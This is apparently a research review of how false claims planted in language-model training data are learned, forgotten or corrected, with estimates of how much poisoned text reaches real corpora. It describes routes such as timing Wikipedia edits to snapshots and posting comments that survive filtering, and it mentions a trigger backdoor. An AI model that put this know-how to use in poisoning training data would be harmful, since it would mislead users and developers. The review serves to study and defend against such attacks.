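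Thirteen of the 15 assertions came in response to the ten prompts that mentioned neither arson nor deliberate lighting. Requests for a public briefing were the most affected, with the claim in seven of nine answers. The model did more than repeat a memorized sentence, because it included the false story in its answers to prompts about the fires in general.

Fewer than half of the false answers gave the number 183, so the team tested whether the number or the wording carried the story. They wrote passages that combined either 24 or 183 people with either "charged" or "arrested for arson", and trained three models on each combination. Each cell below counts answers out of 12, four from each model:

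| Training passages | Asserted arson arrests | Gave the number 183 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0 | 0 |
| 24 people, charged | 0 | 0 |
| 24 people, arrested for arson | 7 | 0 |
| 183 people, charged | 0 | 5 |
| 183 people, arrested for arson | 8 | 5 |

The models learned the wording and the number separately. Passages with the correct number and the wrong wording taught the false story almost as often as passages that got both wrong. After training on passages that said "charged", six to eight of 12 answers correctly described people as charged, but none did after passages that said "arrested" instead. In another 36 answers per condition to the original 12 prompts, the wording had the same effect and the number had a weaker one. The number also faded with further training, but the wrong decisions that depended on it did not.

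The study covers a single model and one family of claims. It also suggests that the models learned the false story only shallowly. They readily included it in open-ended writing, but neither the false number nor the false wording made them more likely to base advice on arson. When the prompt explained the difference between charges, cautions and arrests, models trained on the false posts no longer asserted arson arrests in any of the 12 answers.

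A correction in the training text can also fix one part of a story and leave another wrong. Models trained on the corrected posts got the number of people charged wrong in 18 of 36 answers, about as often as models trained on the false posts (17 of 36). They often said 14 instead of 24.

### Explaining a false answer

Churina and colleagues showed each model a question and the false answer it had given, then asked it to explain its reasoning. Within about the first 300 training steps, the explanations were often fluent. A 7-billion-parameter model said that helium has atomic number 4 because it has four protons. A 3-billion-parameter model, asked about the "unsinkable" ship that sank in 1912, described the Lusitania as a White Star liner that sank on its maiden voyage with more than 1,500 deaths.

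The researchers treat these explanations as evidence that the false facts changed the model's knowledge and not just its output. The ship example suggests otherwise. Every detail except the name belongs to the Titanic, so the model seems to have attached a new name to a story it already knew. The helium explanation follows from the definition of atomic number, which any model could use to justify any value. The prompt also supplied the answer, and the team reports no results from an unmodified model given the same prompt. Many models would probably produce a similar defence.

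After about 1,000 training steps, the models still gave the false answers, but their explanations became incoherent. One model repeated "5 × 6 = 25" ten times. Another named Marseille as the capital of France and then wrote like a traveller asking a forum where to stay. Step-by-step reasoning deteriorated in the same way. The false content may not be the cause, since Tian and Rizoiu's models trained on true statements also began repeating passages after narrow training. Explanations from early in training are therefore a better test of belief than later ones, and the test needs a control model that is given the same false answer.

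### Asking in Russian

The same team translated its questions into Russian, and a native speaker checked that the meaning stayed the same. As training on the false English text went on, the models gave fewer correct answers in both languages. They increasingly gave the false answer in English, while more of their Russian answers matched neither the true nor the false version.

This suggests that the falsehood partly carried over into Russian, in line with the finding by Gaber and colleagues that a document in one language has little effect on answers in another. But the model may have lost correct Russian answers because further training on English text alone weakened its Russian, and the researchers don't describe a truthful control for this test. It would be a clear sign of transfer if the model gave the specific false answer in Russian more often than a control did.

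### When the question takes the falsehood for granted

A model can repeat a falsehood that it never learned. Davide and Collovà tested Minerva-7B on 25 facts, each paired with a falsehood presented in five ways. They put the falsehoods only in the prompts and did not train the model on them.

| How the prompt presented the falsehood | Facts on which the model went along with it (of 25) |
|---|---|
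| Presupposed in a question about something else | 18 |
| Supported by an appeal to consensus | 4 |
| Attributed to an invented source | 3 |
| Stated as a false premise | 3 |
| Suggested by a leading question | 1 |

One example of a presupposed prompt asks how many inhabitants London, the capital of France, has. In the other four versions, the prompt asserts the falsehood more openly and then asks for the truth. The presupposed version both hides the falsehood and asks about something else, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. In all 18 cases, the right answer still ranked among the model's ten most likely words at some point in its internal processing. The model probably had the knowledge to correct the question but did not use it.

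These results make tests of models trained on false claims harder to interpret. If such a model accepts "London, the capital of France" without comment, it may have learned the falsehood or just be going along with the question. Telling these apart requires asking a matched control model the same question. A correct answer is also inconclusive, since a model that names Paris when asked directly may still write a confident paragraph about London as the capital.

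### Which measure suits which purpose

No single test covers all of these cases, so the choice should follow from what the tester needs to know:

| What the tester wants to know | Most suitable measure | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a small dose changed anything | Difference in log-probability between the true and false answers | A matched control, over several training runs |
| How often users would read the false claim | Open-ended answers, scored for the claim as a whole and not for one number | Models trained on corrected and on neutral text |
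| Whether decisions would change | A task with a fixed decision rule | Two truthful copies, to measure normal disagreement |
| Whether the claim has become part of the model's wider knowledge | Tasks that depend on the claim, followed by a challenge | The same model with the claim only in its prompt |
| Whether the model represents the claim as true | A probe tested on facts left out of its training | True facts implanted in the same way |

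For a corpus with a known error rate, the log-probability difference is a natural first test because it takes little compute and responds to small doses. If the difference shrinks, that is a reason to run further tests even if the model still prefers the truth, since decisions in the capital experiments shifted even for facts where it did. The next test should resemble the work the model will do. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B gave nearly the same share of false answers to direct questions, but false choices in the game rose six times as much for Gemma.

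## Does correct data seen later overwrite a falsehood learned earlier?

After a model sees a false claim early in pretraining, it may train on trillions of other tokens and then go through post-training. Most of this later text is unrelated to the claim, though some may state the true version. In the available experiments, unrelated text weakened a learned claim slowly and sometimes not at all. True statements of the same fact quickly restored correct answers to direct questions, but in one experiment they made decisions that depended on the fact much worse. Post-training mostly left false claims in place.

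### How facts fade during pretraining

Chang, Park and colleagues (*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, 2024) measured how quickly a model forgets a new fact when later training text doesn't repeat it. They used OLMo, an open model whose developers published copies saved during pretraining, and resumed training from copies trained on about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They added passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars led by a politician called Zorgon. Some passages appeared once, some ten times in the same wording, and some ten times in different wordings. The models then trained for another 1,500 steps on ordinary text, at about 4.2 million tokens per step.

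Each passage immediately raised the log-probability of the phrases it taught, and the gain then shrank until the next passage. After the last one, the share of the gain that remained, R, fell in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of the number of later steps, t:

R(t₂) ≈ R(t₁) − a · log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

In the 7-billion-parameter model, every tenfold increase in later training removed 14% to 26% of the original gain. For a reworded fact in the earliest copy, about a third of the gain remains on the fitted line after 4.2 billion tokens of other text, and about a seventh after 42 billion. The fitted lines reach zero after 70 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens, depending on the copy and the test. These end points are rough because they are more than ten times beyond the last measurement.

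A false claim that appears in a short burst early in pretraining should therefore have mostly faded by the end. A claim that keeps appearing can build up, because each new appearance adds to what remains of the earlier gains. The 250 documents that taught a 13-billion-parameter model to write gibberish appeared about once per billion tokens, far more often than the fitted line would require. Nothing in Chang and colleagues' training data contradicted the invented passages, and they note that conflicting text might change how often a fact has to recur.

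Identical copies produced a larger gain than reworded ones, but that gain faded faster, and the two ended up at about the same level. Ten copies of one false article may therefore have no more lasting effect than ten rewritten versions. The researchers measured only log-probabilities and did not test whether the models would write the invented facts in their answers.

### Unrelated text that left the falsehood in place

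Tian and Rizoiu tested whether further training on unrelated text weakens false claims about capitals that models have already learned, and found no fading in the models' written answers. They started with 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on 1,000 false and 465 true statements about each target country. They then trained these models for another 2,048 updates, about 2.1 million tokens, on 120 geography statements that left out the target countries. The number of answers that began with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 of 165, and increased in each of the three runs.

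The later text repeated the same 120 statements, each roughly 900 to 2,200 times if they were as long as those in the original corpus (8 to 20 tokens). This repetition may have taught the models to reply with a bare city name, and for the target countries the most likely name was still the false one. The preference scores weakly support this explanation, because they moved slightly towards the truth while the written answers got worse. The models favoured the true capital in 9 of 165 comparisons after 512 updates and in 14 after 2,048.

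More varied text did not remove the falsehood either. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it 128,000 tokens of background documents that were new to the models. Both models got better at predicting other unseen text, but when asked for a factual sentence, Llama still gave the false capital for 11 of 12 countries and Gemma for all 12. The researchers ran the experiment once per model.

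These results don't contradict the fading in pretraining, because the later training was short. When Chang and colleagues repeated their experiment with batches 16 times smaller, the fitted line for the gain reached zero after 2 to 9 billion tokens, or at least 6,000 steps. Even at that faster rate, a few thousand steps would leave part of the gain. The false capitals were also presented thousands of times, compared with ten for an invented passage.

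### Facts that disappear from answers but leave a trace

A model can stop giving an answer without losing what it learned. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model 20 invented facts, one after another. Most conflicted with what the model already knew. One, for example, was about a metal that melts when cooled. One version of the training text repeated each fact in two fixed formats, and the other used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences.

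After the twentieth fact, the model trained on repeated statements answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly, compared with 46% for the model trained on varied examples. On a second set of facts, the figures were 3% and 37%. To find out why, the researchers taught the model one fact and then ten others, varying the style of training separately for the first fact and the later ones. The table shows how often the model still answered questions about the first fact correctly.

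| Training text for the first fact | Ten later facts as repeated statements | Ten later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The style of the later text made a difference of about 38 points, while the style of the first fact made hardly any. Repetitive later training seems to displace earlier facts. Models trained on repeated statements no longer gave any correct answers about 54 facts, counting each fact once per training run. Of the 327 wrong answers about these facts, 225 contained material from a fact the model had learned later.

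Yet a median of 69% of the original gain in log-probability remained for these 54 facts. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a model can forget a fact without erasing it. The evidence is indirect, because they tracked one statement per fact and did not show that anyone could recover the answers. Repeating one sentence also changed the weights more than training on varied examples did, so the difference between the two training styles may be partly due to the size of that change. The model became less capable in general, and even after training on varied examples, its average score on a small set of unrelated tasks fell from 81.0% to 62.3%.

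For false claims, this means that a test of written answers after later training can miss a falsehood that still has a raised probability.

### The bushfire number that faded

Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment shows how an exact detail can fade while answers stay wrong. They asked each model how many people police had charged with deliberately lighting fires. The correct answer was 24, while the false posts gave 183. Three models per condition each answered 16 such questions at step 252 of training and again at step 1,000. A fixed rule then compared each reply with thresholds of 50 and 100, as an agency might when deciding whether to launch a campaign. The true number is below both, so any reply above either threshold led to a wrong decision.

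| Training text | Replies of 183, step 252 | Replies of 183, step 1,000 | Wrong decisions, step 252 | Wrong decisions, step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False posts | 22 of 48 | 3 of 48 | 78 of 96 | 86 of 96 |
| Neutral text | not given | not given | 55 of 96 | 68 of 96 |
| Corrected posts | not given | not given | not given | 48 of 96 |

The models trained on the false posts almost stopped answering 183, but most of their answers changed to 133, which is also above both thresholds. Tian and Rizoiu interpret this as the models forgetting the exact number but retaining that it was large.

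The neutral condition weakens this interpretation. Models that never saw the false posts also drifted upwards, often to 133, and their wrong decisions rose by 13, compared with 8 for models that saw the posts. The gap between the two conditions shrank from 23 wrong decisions to 18. All three conditions included true passages saying that 183 people had faced some form of legal action, and the neutral models may have picked up a large number from these. Models that saw the false posts still made more errors at the end, but the posts probably did not cause the rise between the two checkpoints.

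The false passages were also part of the same training run, so the fading doesn't show the effect of later unrelated text alone. No model gave the correct number, 24, at the end, and even the models trained on the corrected posts made the wrong decision half the time.

### True statements of the same fact

Training on the truth corrected direct answers quickly. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu replaced all the true statements about 11 countries with false ones that gave each country the capital of another in the group. They then trained the same models on the true capitals for 2,048 updates. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models again favoured the truth in 96.4% to 100% of direct comparisons.

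The original knowledge probably survives beneath the false version, which would help explain the speed of the repair. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Holmov and colleagues of facts changed by editing a model's weights directly. A mask over less than 10% of the edited weights reversed more than 70% of the edits it had not been fitted to. However, editing weights directly is not the same as training on false documents.

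In Guess the Capital, a fixed program picks one of eight city cards based on the model's yes-or-no answers. The corrected models reached 10.8% accuracy, slightly below the 12.5% expected from picking at random. Models that had learned only true capitals before receiving the same correction reached 88.4%.

The program chose the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, so the falsehood had not simply survived in its decisions. On 696 boards, the program chose the wrong card even though the model favoured the truth in all five direct wordings. The yes-or-no answers had become almost random. The models answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions for which that was correct and to 49.0% of the others. Some questions put the true and false capitals in the same group, so believing either one would lead to the same answer. Even on these, the models were right 39.1% of the time, compared with 86.1% for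 the corrected controls.

Before the correction, the falsely trained models had scored between 81.1% and 93.5% in the game. The false statements alone had therefore done little damage to their scores, and the collapse happened while the models were relearning the truth. Tian and Rizoiu do not identify the mechanism. Perhaps two rounds of intensive training in opposite directions disturbed the weights that the models use for questions about lists, which neither round had included.

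### Separating the correction from the extra training

To separate the effect of the correction from that of further training in general, Tian and Rizoiu compared four conditions. They took a falsely trained model and a truthfully trained one, and gave each either the true statements or the same amount of unrelated text, which they call replay. They then calculated

(false start: correction − replay) − (truthful start: correction − replay).

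Suppose a model trained on falsehoods scores 70% in the game after replay and 10% after correction, while the truthful model scores 90% and 88%. The score after correction is 60 points lower than after replay for the first model and 2 points lower for the second. The difference, −58 points, is the additional drop for the model trained on falsehoods.

The actual values in the three runs were −67.3, −27.3 and −72.4 points, an average of about −56. The gap between the two kinds of model after correction was about 78 points. The remaining 22 points must therefore also have been there after replay, when neither model had seen the true statements again.

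This comparison worked in only one setting. The researchers planned to test three models on three kinds of fact (capitals, atomic numbers and US postal abbreviations). Six of the nine combinations failed before any false training because the clean models could not play the game well enough. In two others, Llama with capitals and Qwen with postal abbreviations, at least one truthful model fell below the required 80% after correction. The remaining evidence comes from one small model and one kind of fact, in three runs that each used a different set of countries. It shows that correction can restore a model's answers without restoring its skill, but not how often this happens.

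### When the truth had never left the corpus

The outcome was much better for the models from the test of unrelated text, which had read the false statements beside true ones:

| | False statements replaced true ones | False statements added beside true ones |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for the truth after correction | 96.4–100% | 98.8% |
| Game accuracy before correction | 81.1–93.5% | 88.8% |
| Game accuracy after correction | 10.8% | 82.7% |

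Keeping some true statements in the corpus may have protected the models, but the two experiments also differed in other ways, including the choice of false capitals, the boards and the numerical precision of the scoring. The controls were also weaker in the second experiment, where four of the six truthful conditions, counting both correction and replay, finished at 80% or below. The difference that isolates correction ranged from −3.6 to +30.9 points, so it does not show a consistent disadvantage.

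The falsehood still affected the corrected models. Their median log-probability margin in favour of the true capital was between 4.5 and 5.1, compared with 12.9 to 16.8 for the controls. When the prompt told them to use the false capital, they picked it on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for the controls. Adding the true capital to the prompt eliminated one corrected model's remaining errors. It got 43 of 55 boards right without the addition, 55 with it, and 44 when the prompt included an irrelevant fact instead.

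### How many true statements undo a false one?

Frequency matching gives a first estimate. If F statements are false, the number of true statements needed to bring the false share down to s is

T = F(1 − s) / s.

A corpus needs nine true statements for every false one to reduce the false answer to 10% of samples, and 99 to reduce it to 1%. With greedy decoding, a simple majority of true statements would be enough for the model to give the true answer.

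These numbers are probably too high when the true statements come last. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu took a Gemma model that had been trained on false capitals and showed it each true capital 32 times. It then answered all 48 direct tests correctly. They had probably shown it each false capital 128 times, as in their other Gemma runs. If so, one later true presentation for every four false ones was enough to correct the model's direct answers.

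The same 32 presentations helped much less on a two-step task in which the model had to use the capital to work out which dispatch group a country belonged to. Only 7 of 24 cases passed both the factual test and every variant of this task, and adding practice on unrelated symbolic tasks lowered this to 3. Truthful training had already cut the number of correct decisions from 94 to 32 of 96, so the falsehood was not the main cause of the poor results.

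The models' direct answers stayed corrected through at least some further training. After the correction, Llama and Gemma trained on another 512,000 tokens that did not mention the target countries, and neither gave a false capital on any of 48 factual tests. Training on unrelated text did not undo the recent correction, just as it had not undone a recent falsehood.

None of these studies kept the number of false statements fixed and varied the number of true ones, so we don't know how many true statements are needed to repair a model. The corrections were also unusually favourable, because they stated the fact directly, many times and close together. On the web, a correction may be a single sentence in a long article, and the false version may keep appearing. In the medical study, probably few of the correct medical questions used for further training addressed the particular claims in the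 false articles, which may be why that training did not repair the models.

### Post-training

Instruction and preference training come last, which should help them overwrite earlier falsehoods, but their data seldom mentions the false claim. The false comparisons that Zhang and colleagues planted in pretraining were still measurable after post-training. Theirs is the only experiment described so far that followed the order developers use, with false claims in pretraining and ordinary post-training afterward.

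Tian and Rizoiu instead alternated false documents with instruction tuning on Dolly-15k, a public set of requests and replies. Only one pair of 9-billion-parameter Qwen models completed this training and played the game. The falsely trained model in that pair still favoured Beijing as the capital of Spain on all five direct tests, but it chose Madrid on all 150 boards in the game. Instruction tuning may not explain the correct choices, because the false capitals had little effect on this model's game even without it.

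The mixture also did not restore general knowledge. Models trained on both false documents and instructions scored lower on MMLU than models trained only on instructions, by 2.0 points when the false claim was about Spain's capital and 1.6 points when it was about the spleen. The comparison models had twice as much instruction tuning, and no models were trained on true documents in place of the false ones, so it is unclear whether the false content caused these gaps.

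### Does early or late exposure leave the stronger trace?

Chang and colleagues' fading curve favours facts seen late in training. By the same fitted line as before, a fact would keep about 47% of its gain after another billion tokens, but only 7% after another 100 billion. How far the model is into pretraining seems to matter less. Later checkpoints of OLMo did not gain more from each passage than earlier ones. Souly and colleagues similarly found that models at different stages of pretraining learned a planted behaviour at about the same speed.

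The copy from the end of pretraining forgot identical passages more slowly. On exact recall, it lost 20% of the gain for each tenfold increase in steps, compared with 26% for the earliest copy. But developers lower the learning rate as pretraining goes on, and when the researchers used the same rate for every copy, the difference disappeared. Facts learned late in pretraining last longer because fewer and smaller updates follow them.

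A late falsehood may also be harder for a model to learn, however. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* suggests that a model acquires much of its factual knowledge early, especially frequent facts. A false claim about a well-known subject would therefore conflict with what the model has already learned if it appeared near the end of training, but hardly at all if it appeared near the beginning. Later true statements would then gradually weaken the early falsehood.

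Facts that change over time offer indirect evidence on whether newer text replaces older text. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) collected 8,746 cases in which one person succeeded another in a position, such as head of state or chief executive. They asked four open models who held each position. The models assigned the former holder a higher probability than the successor in 53% to 54% of cases, although some of the models may never have learned the successor's name.

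The researchers therefore looked only at cases where the model gave the newer name a reasonable probability when the question included a date. In 4% to 10% of these, the model still preferred the former holder without a date and the successor with one. Adding a date to the prompt recovered the newer name in 61% to 81% of the conflicting cases. In these models, the newer fact had not overwritten the older one, and the wording of the question determined which name the model gave.

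This does not test training order, because pretraining usually mixes documents from different years, so the order of the training data doesn't match the order of events. A model may favour an older fact because more documents mention it. Hossain and colleagues propose this explanation but test it only indirectly. A model can also learn both the true and false versions of a claim. If corrections appear mainly in a recognisable setting, such as dated fact-checks, the model may give the truth in that setting and the falsehood elsewhere.

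*Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that a linear classifier can read from a model's activations how recently information appeared in training. A model could use this signal to tell a correction from the claim it corrects, but the finding doesn't show that the model favors the more recent version.

The experiments in which recent text clearly dominates, such as those of Churina and colleagues and the capital corrections, all used continued pretraining on narrow material, with little other text between the new statements. They therefore probably overstate how much document order matters within a single pretraining run. None of the studies described here placed the same false statements early in one pretraining run and late in another while keeping the true statements the same.

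## How much false text reaches real training corpora?

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose how much false text to include. Developers who train on web text don't choose this amount and rarely know it. Some researchers have calculated how much text an outsider could alter, and others have searched public corpora for text from propaganda outlets, but neither group has counted the false statements in a corpus.

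### Wikipedia at the moment of a snapshot

Developers who train on Wikipedia normally use a snapshot, a complete copy that Wikimedia publishes on a regular schedule. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a bad edit that is live when the snapshot copies the article stays in that snapshot permanently. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimated that an outsider could get altered versions of 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles into a snapshot. They based this on how precisely an outsider could predict when an article would be copied and how long editors had taken to undo bad edits over 18 months.

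Carlini and colleagues calculated that 6.5% is possible, but they made no edits. Their calculation allows one attempt per article and ignores editing limits and bans, which they say would probably keep anyone from reaching 6.5%. For 35 other languages, the estimates range from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

Zhang and colleagues used this estimate to argue that their dose of 0.1% was realistic. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the pretraining data for OLMo, so they multiplied 6.5% by 4.3% and concluded that an outsider could alter up to 0.27% of the corpus (the product is closer to 0.28%). But the 6.5% is a share of articles, and they treated it as a share of tokens, which is only right if the false text replaces the whole of each affected article. If each edit changed 25 words in a 500-word article, false tokens would make up about 0.014% of the corpus.

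Wikipedia's share of training data also seems to have shrunk. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer corpus for the OLMo models. The same calculation with that share gives 0.004% of documents. The two shares may not be strictly comparable, since the 0.067% counts documents and the 4.3% probably counts tokens. However, a smaller share would not reduce the number of altered articles, and for an obscure claim that number may matter more than the share.

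Carlini and colleagues also proposed two defences. Copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of them from a briefly altered version. Holding each snapshot for a day to include editors' corrections would raise the proportion of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. The team notified Wikimedia, whose researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper does not report that Wikimedia adopted either change.

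### Comments on ordinary web pages

Most documents in recent public corpora, including 97% of those in Dolma 3, come from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Graf and colleagues therefore asked how much false text could get in through public comments, which let people add text to pages they don't own. Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that text aimed at a randomly chosen page ends up in the finished corpus. It multiplies the chances that the page accepts comments, that the comment remains after software converts the page to plain text, and that the page passes the developer's filters.

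The researchers posted nothing on live sites. They looked for comment sections in 181,857 archived pages, replaced existing comments with invented ones in saved copies, and ran these through the tools used to build Dolma 3. The last column below applies their rates to 100,000 crawled pages:

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
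| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| The page passes simple rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% | 704 |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

The result is about 0.13% (the paper's introduction gives 0.15%). The filters passed similar shares of pages with real comments (7.2%) and pages with invented ones (5.5%). Removing duplicate documents made no difference, which is unsurprising because that filter compares whole pages, and two different pages remain different when the same comment appears on both.

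Graf and colleagues compare 0.13% with Wikipedia's smaller 0.067%, but the first is a share of crawled pages and the second is a share of the finished corpus. If 7.2% of all crawled pages passed the filters, 100,000 pages would leave 7,200 documents, and the 134 with a false comment would be 1.9% of those. The comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, so in documents of 1,000 tokens they would make up about 0.09% of all tokens.

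These figures are upper limits, because reaching them would require posting successfully on every page that has comments. In a separate count, only about 23% of such pages had a form that accepted comments without an account, and moderators or spam protection would stop some comments. Graf and colleagues also tested only one set of filters, and other developers may use stricter ones.

### Why survival matters more than the amount posted

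Only about 4% of the pages that carried a false comment in the simulation reached the finished corpus. At that rate, a million comments would leave about 40,000 documents. Graf and colleagues found no advertisement text in more than a million advertising slots on archived pages, because advertisements load only when a browser opens the page. A million advertisements would therefore probably leave no documents. The amount of false text posted is of little use for estimating how much reaches a corpus without a survival rate for that kind of text.

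The filters in this pipeline remove pages that look like poor text, but they do not check facts. An invented comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed every step. The filters evaluate whole pages, so a short comment has little effect on the result. When the researchers had a language model repeatedly revise comments in response to the filters' decisions, the comments did not become significantly more likely to survive, which suggests that the surrounding page mattered more than the wording.

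Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. After this rewriting, planted strings of gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents and a planted trigger phrase in 6.7%, but a plain claim that one company's product is better than another's survived in 65.3%. Rewriting may therefore protect a corpus much better against triggers than against ordinary false statements.

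Evidence from real propaganda also shows that the volume of text in a corpus is a poor guide to what a model will reproduce. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank, tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with training data up to December 2023, could continue known articles from their opening sentences. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that the model reproduced almost word for word an article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biolabs in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The researchers could not get the model to reproduce any page from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian influence operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

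A model can learn from a page without being able to recite it, so failing the test does not prove that the page was missing from the training data. Reciting an article does not show that the model would assert its claims when asked a question, and the model may have read copies on other sites. Still, the result shows that an article's presence in Common Crawl poorly predicts whether a model memorises it.

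### What researchers have found in open corpora

The best recent measurements identify text by its publisher. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb, a public corpus of filtered web pages, for outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. They used an existing database to separate outlets under editorial control from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. The last two rows of the table multiply their figures:

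| English pages in FineWeb | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State media, share of all pages | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Controlled outlets, share of state media pages | 39% | 93% |
| Controlled outlets, share of all pages | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent outlets, share of all pages | 0.22% | 0.01% |

In the rise from 39% to 93%, controlled outlets gained only 0.04 percentage points of the whole corpus. Much of the change came from the loss of independent broadcasters, which Li and colleagues believe disappeared from the later crawls because they began to block web crawlers. The share of false text about a subject can therefore rise when accurate publishers withdraw, even if nobody publishes more falsehoods. These percentages also apply the 2025 classification to all years. With the 2022 version, the rise is from 33% to 82%.

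State media make up far more of the text in some smaller languages, such as Uyghur (17.8% of pages) and Belarusian (7.8%). Controlled outlets account for about 60% of the state media pages in both languages.

The share also depends on the subject. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, another public corpus, with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24% for those with terms connected with the Communist Party's plenary meetings. A document matched if its five-word sequences were similar enough to those of a state article, so some matches may only quote official text (see the companion page *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training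 data?*).

These figures don't measure how much of the text is false. State newspapers also print football results and weather forecasts, and Li and colleagues explicitly make no judgement about accuracy. A search for state media also misses false claims that come from private sites, forums and honest mistakes. Alber and colleagues sorted The Pile by whether strangers could have added text, so they too measured how exposed the corpus was to false text, not how much it contained.

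Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model by continuing the pretraining of Llama-2-13b, a Meta model, on state-coordinated articles. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to Chinese prompts about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. This measures tone, which can change without any false fact, and concentrated training on these articles is very different from mixing them into a corpus at 1.64%.

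### Text that a chatbot looks up

A chatbot can repeat a falsehood that was not in its model's training data, because many chatbots search the web and add the pages they find to the prompt. Reports on the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, often confuse search results with training data.

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that leading chatbots had repeated the network's narratives in 33% of their responses. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) covered the report under a headline about training data, but the NewsGuard passage it quotes refers to "retrieved data". The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* also presents the audit as evidence about training data. The American Sunlight Project, which popularised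 the term "LLM grooming" for such campaigns, wrote more cautiously of a "likelihood" that the network's text was entering training data.

The dates suggest that most of the 33% came from live search. DFRLab found only 37 of the network's English articles in Common Crawl in November 2024, four months before the audit, and chatbots available in March 2025 had mostly learned from earlier text. The evidence isn't conclusive, because companies also run their own crawlers. ISD's *Link by link* reports that the network mainly republishes posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels and articles from state media, so a model could also have learned the same narratives from the originals.

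By November 2025, Common Crawl held about 40,000 of the network's English pages, a thousandfold increase in a year. Those pages made up only about 0.002% of the roughly 2 billion pages in one crawl, before any filtering. ISD counts more than 5.8 million articles published by the network in many languages. The Common Crawl figure covers only English, but the gap is another sign that the number of articles published greatly overstates how many reach an archive.

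DFRLab expects these pages to skew future models and writes that only full retraining can remove harmful content from a model's weights. The evidence for both claims is weak. DFRLab could not test the network's effect on a model, because most of the articles are newer than the training data of the model it used. The 250-document result it cites was about models producing gibberish after a trigger. Tian and Rizoiu used further training to correct models' direct answers about capitals, though this did not always correct the models' decisions.

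Retrieved text can change a model's answers without further training. Li and colleagues asked four existing models which country owns each of 251 disputed territories, and supplied articles from state media with the questions. Agreement with Wikipedia fell in 8 of 16 combinations of model and source, and rose in 2. With Wikipedia articles instead, agreement rose in 7 of 8 cases, which is partly expected because the answers were scored against Wikipedia.

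A chatbot's operator can block a website from search results at any time, but a developer has to remove its pages from the training data before training. To tell whether a false answer came from training data or a search result, a tester can ask the same question with search switched off. If the falsehood disappears, it probably came from a retrieved page.

### Real doses beside experimental ones

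The corpus shares in this section overlap with the range that researchers have tested:

| Text | Share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Altered Wikipedia articles in older OLMo data | up to 0.28% | What an outsider could alter |
| Altered Wikipedia articles in Dolma 3 | up to 0.004% of documents | What an outsider could alter |
| False comments that survive filtering | up to 0.13% of crawled pages | What an outsider could add |
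| Controlled state media in English FineWeb, 2025 | 0.18% of pages | Source, true or false |
| State-coordinated text in Chinese CulturaX | 1.64% of documents | Source, true or false |
| English Pravda pages in Common Crawl | about 0.002% of one crawl | Archived pages before filtering |

The overlap is less informative than it looks, because researchers usually devote the whole dose to a few claims. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents to implant one false fact. Common Crawl contains as many English Pravda pages, but those cover many subjects. However, few outlets outside Russia wrote about the supposed laboratories in Ukraine, as DFRLab points out, so even a modest number of articles could give that story a high claim share.

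Graf and colleagues provide the most direct test of low doses for ordinary claims. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text from Dolma 3, with a small share of invented statements favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Each model received statements about one pair. They then measured how often it gave a higher probability to the favoured company on 20 new questions. These are the averages over three pairs for the largest model:

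| Planted share of tokens | After pretraining | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Before instruction tuning, a dose of 0.001% of training tokens shifted the preference by 11 points, and the effect levelled off at about 0.01%. But this model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even 0.001% was 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 short statements of the same preference. Few false claims on the open web are likely to appear that many times after filtering.

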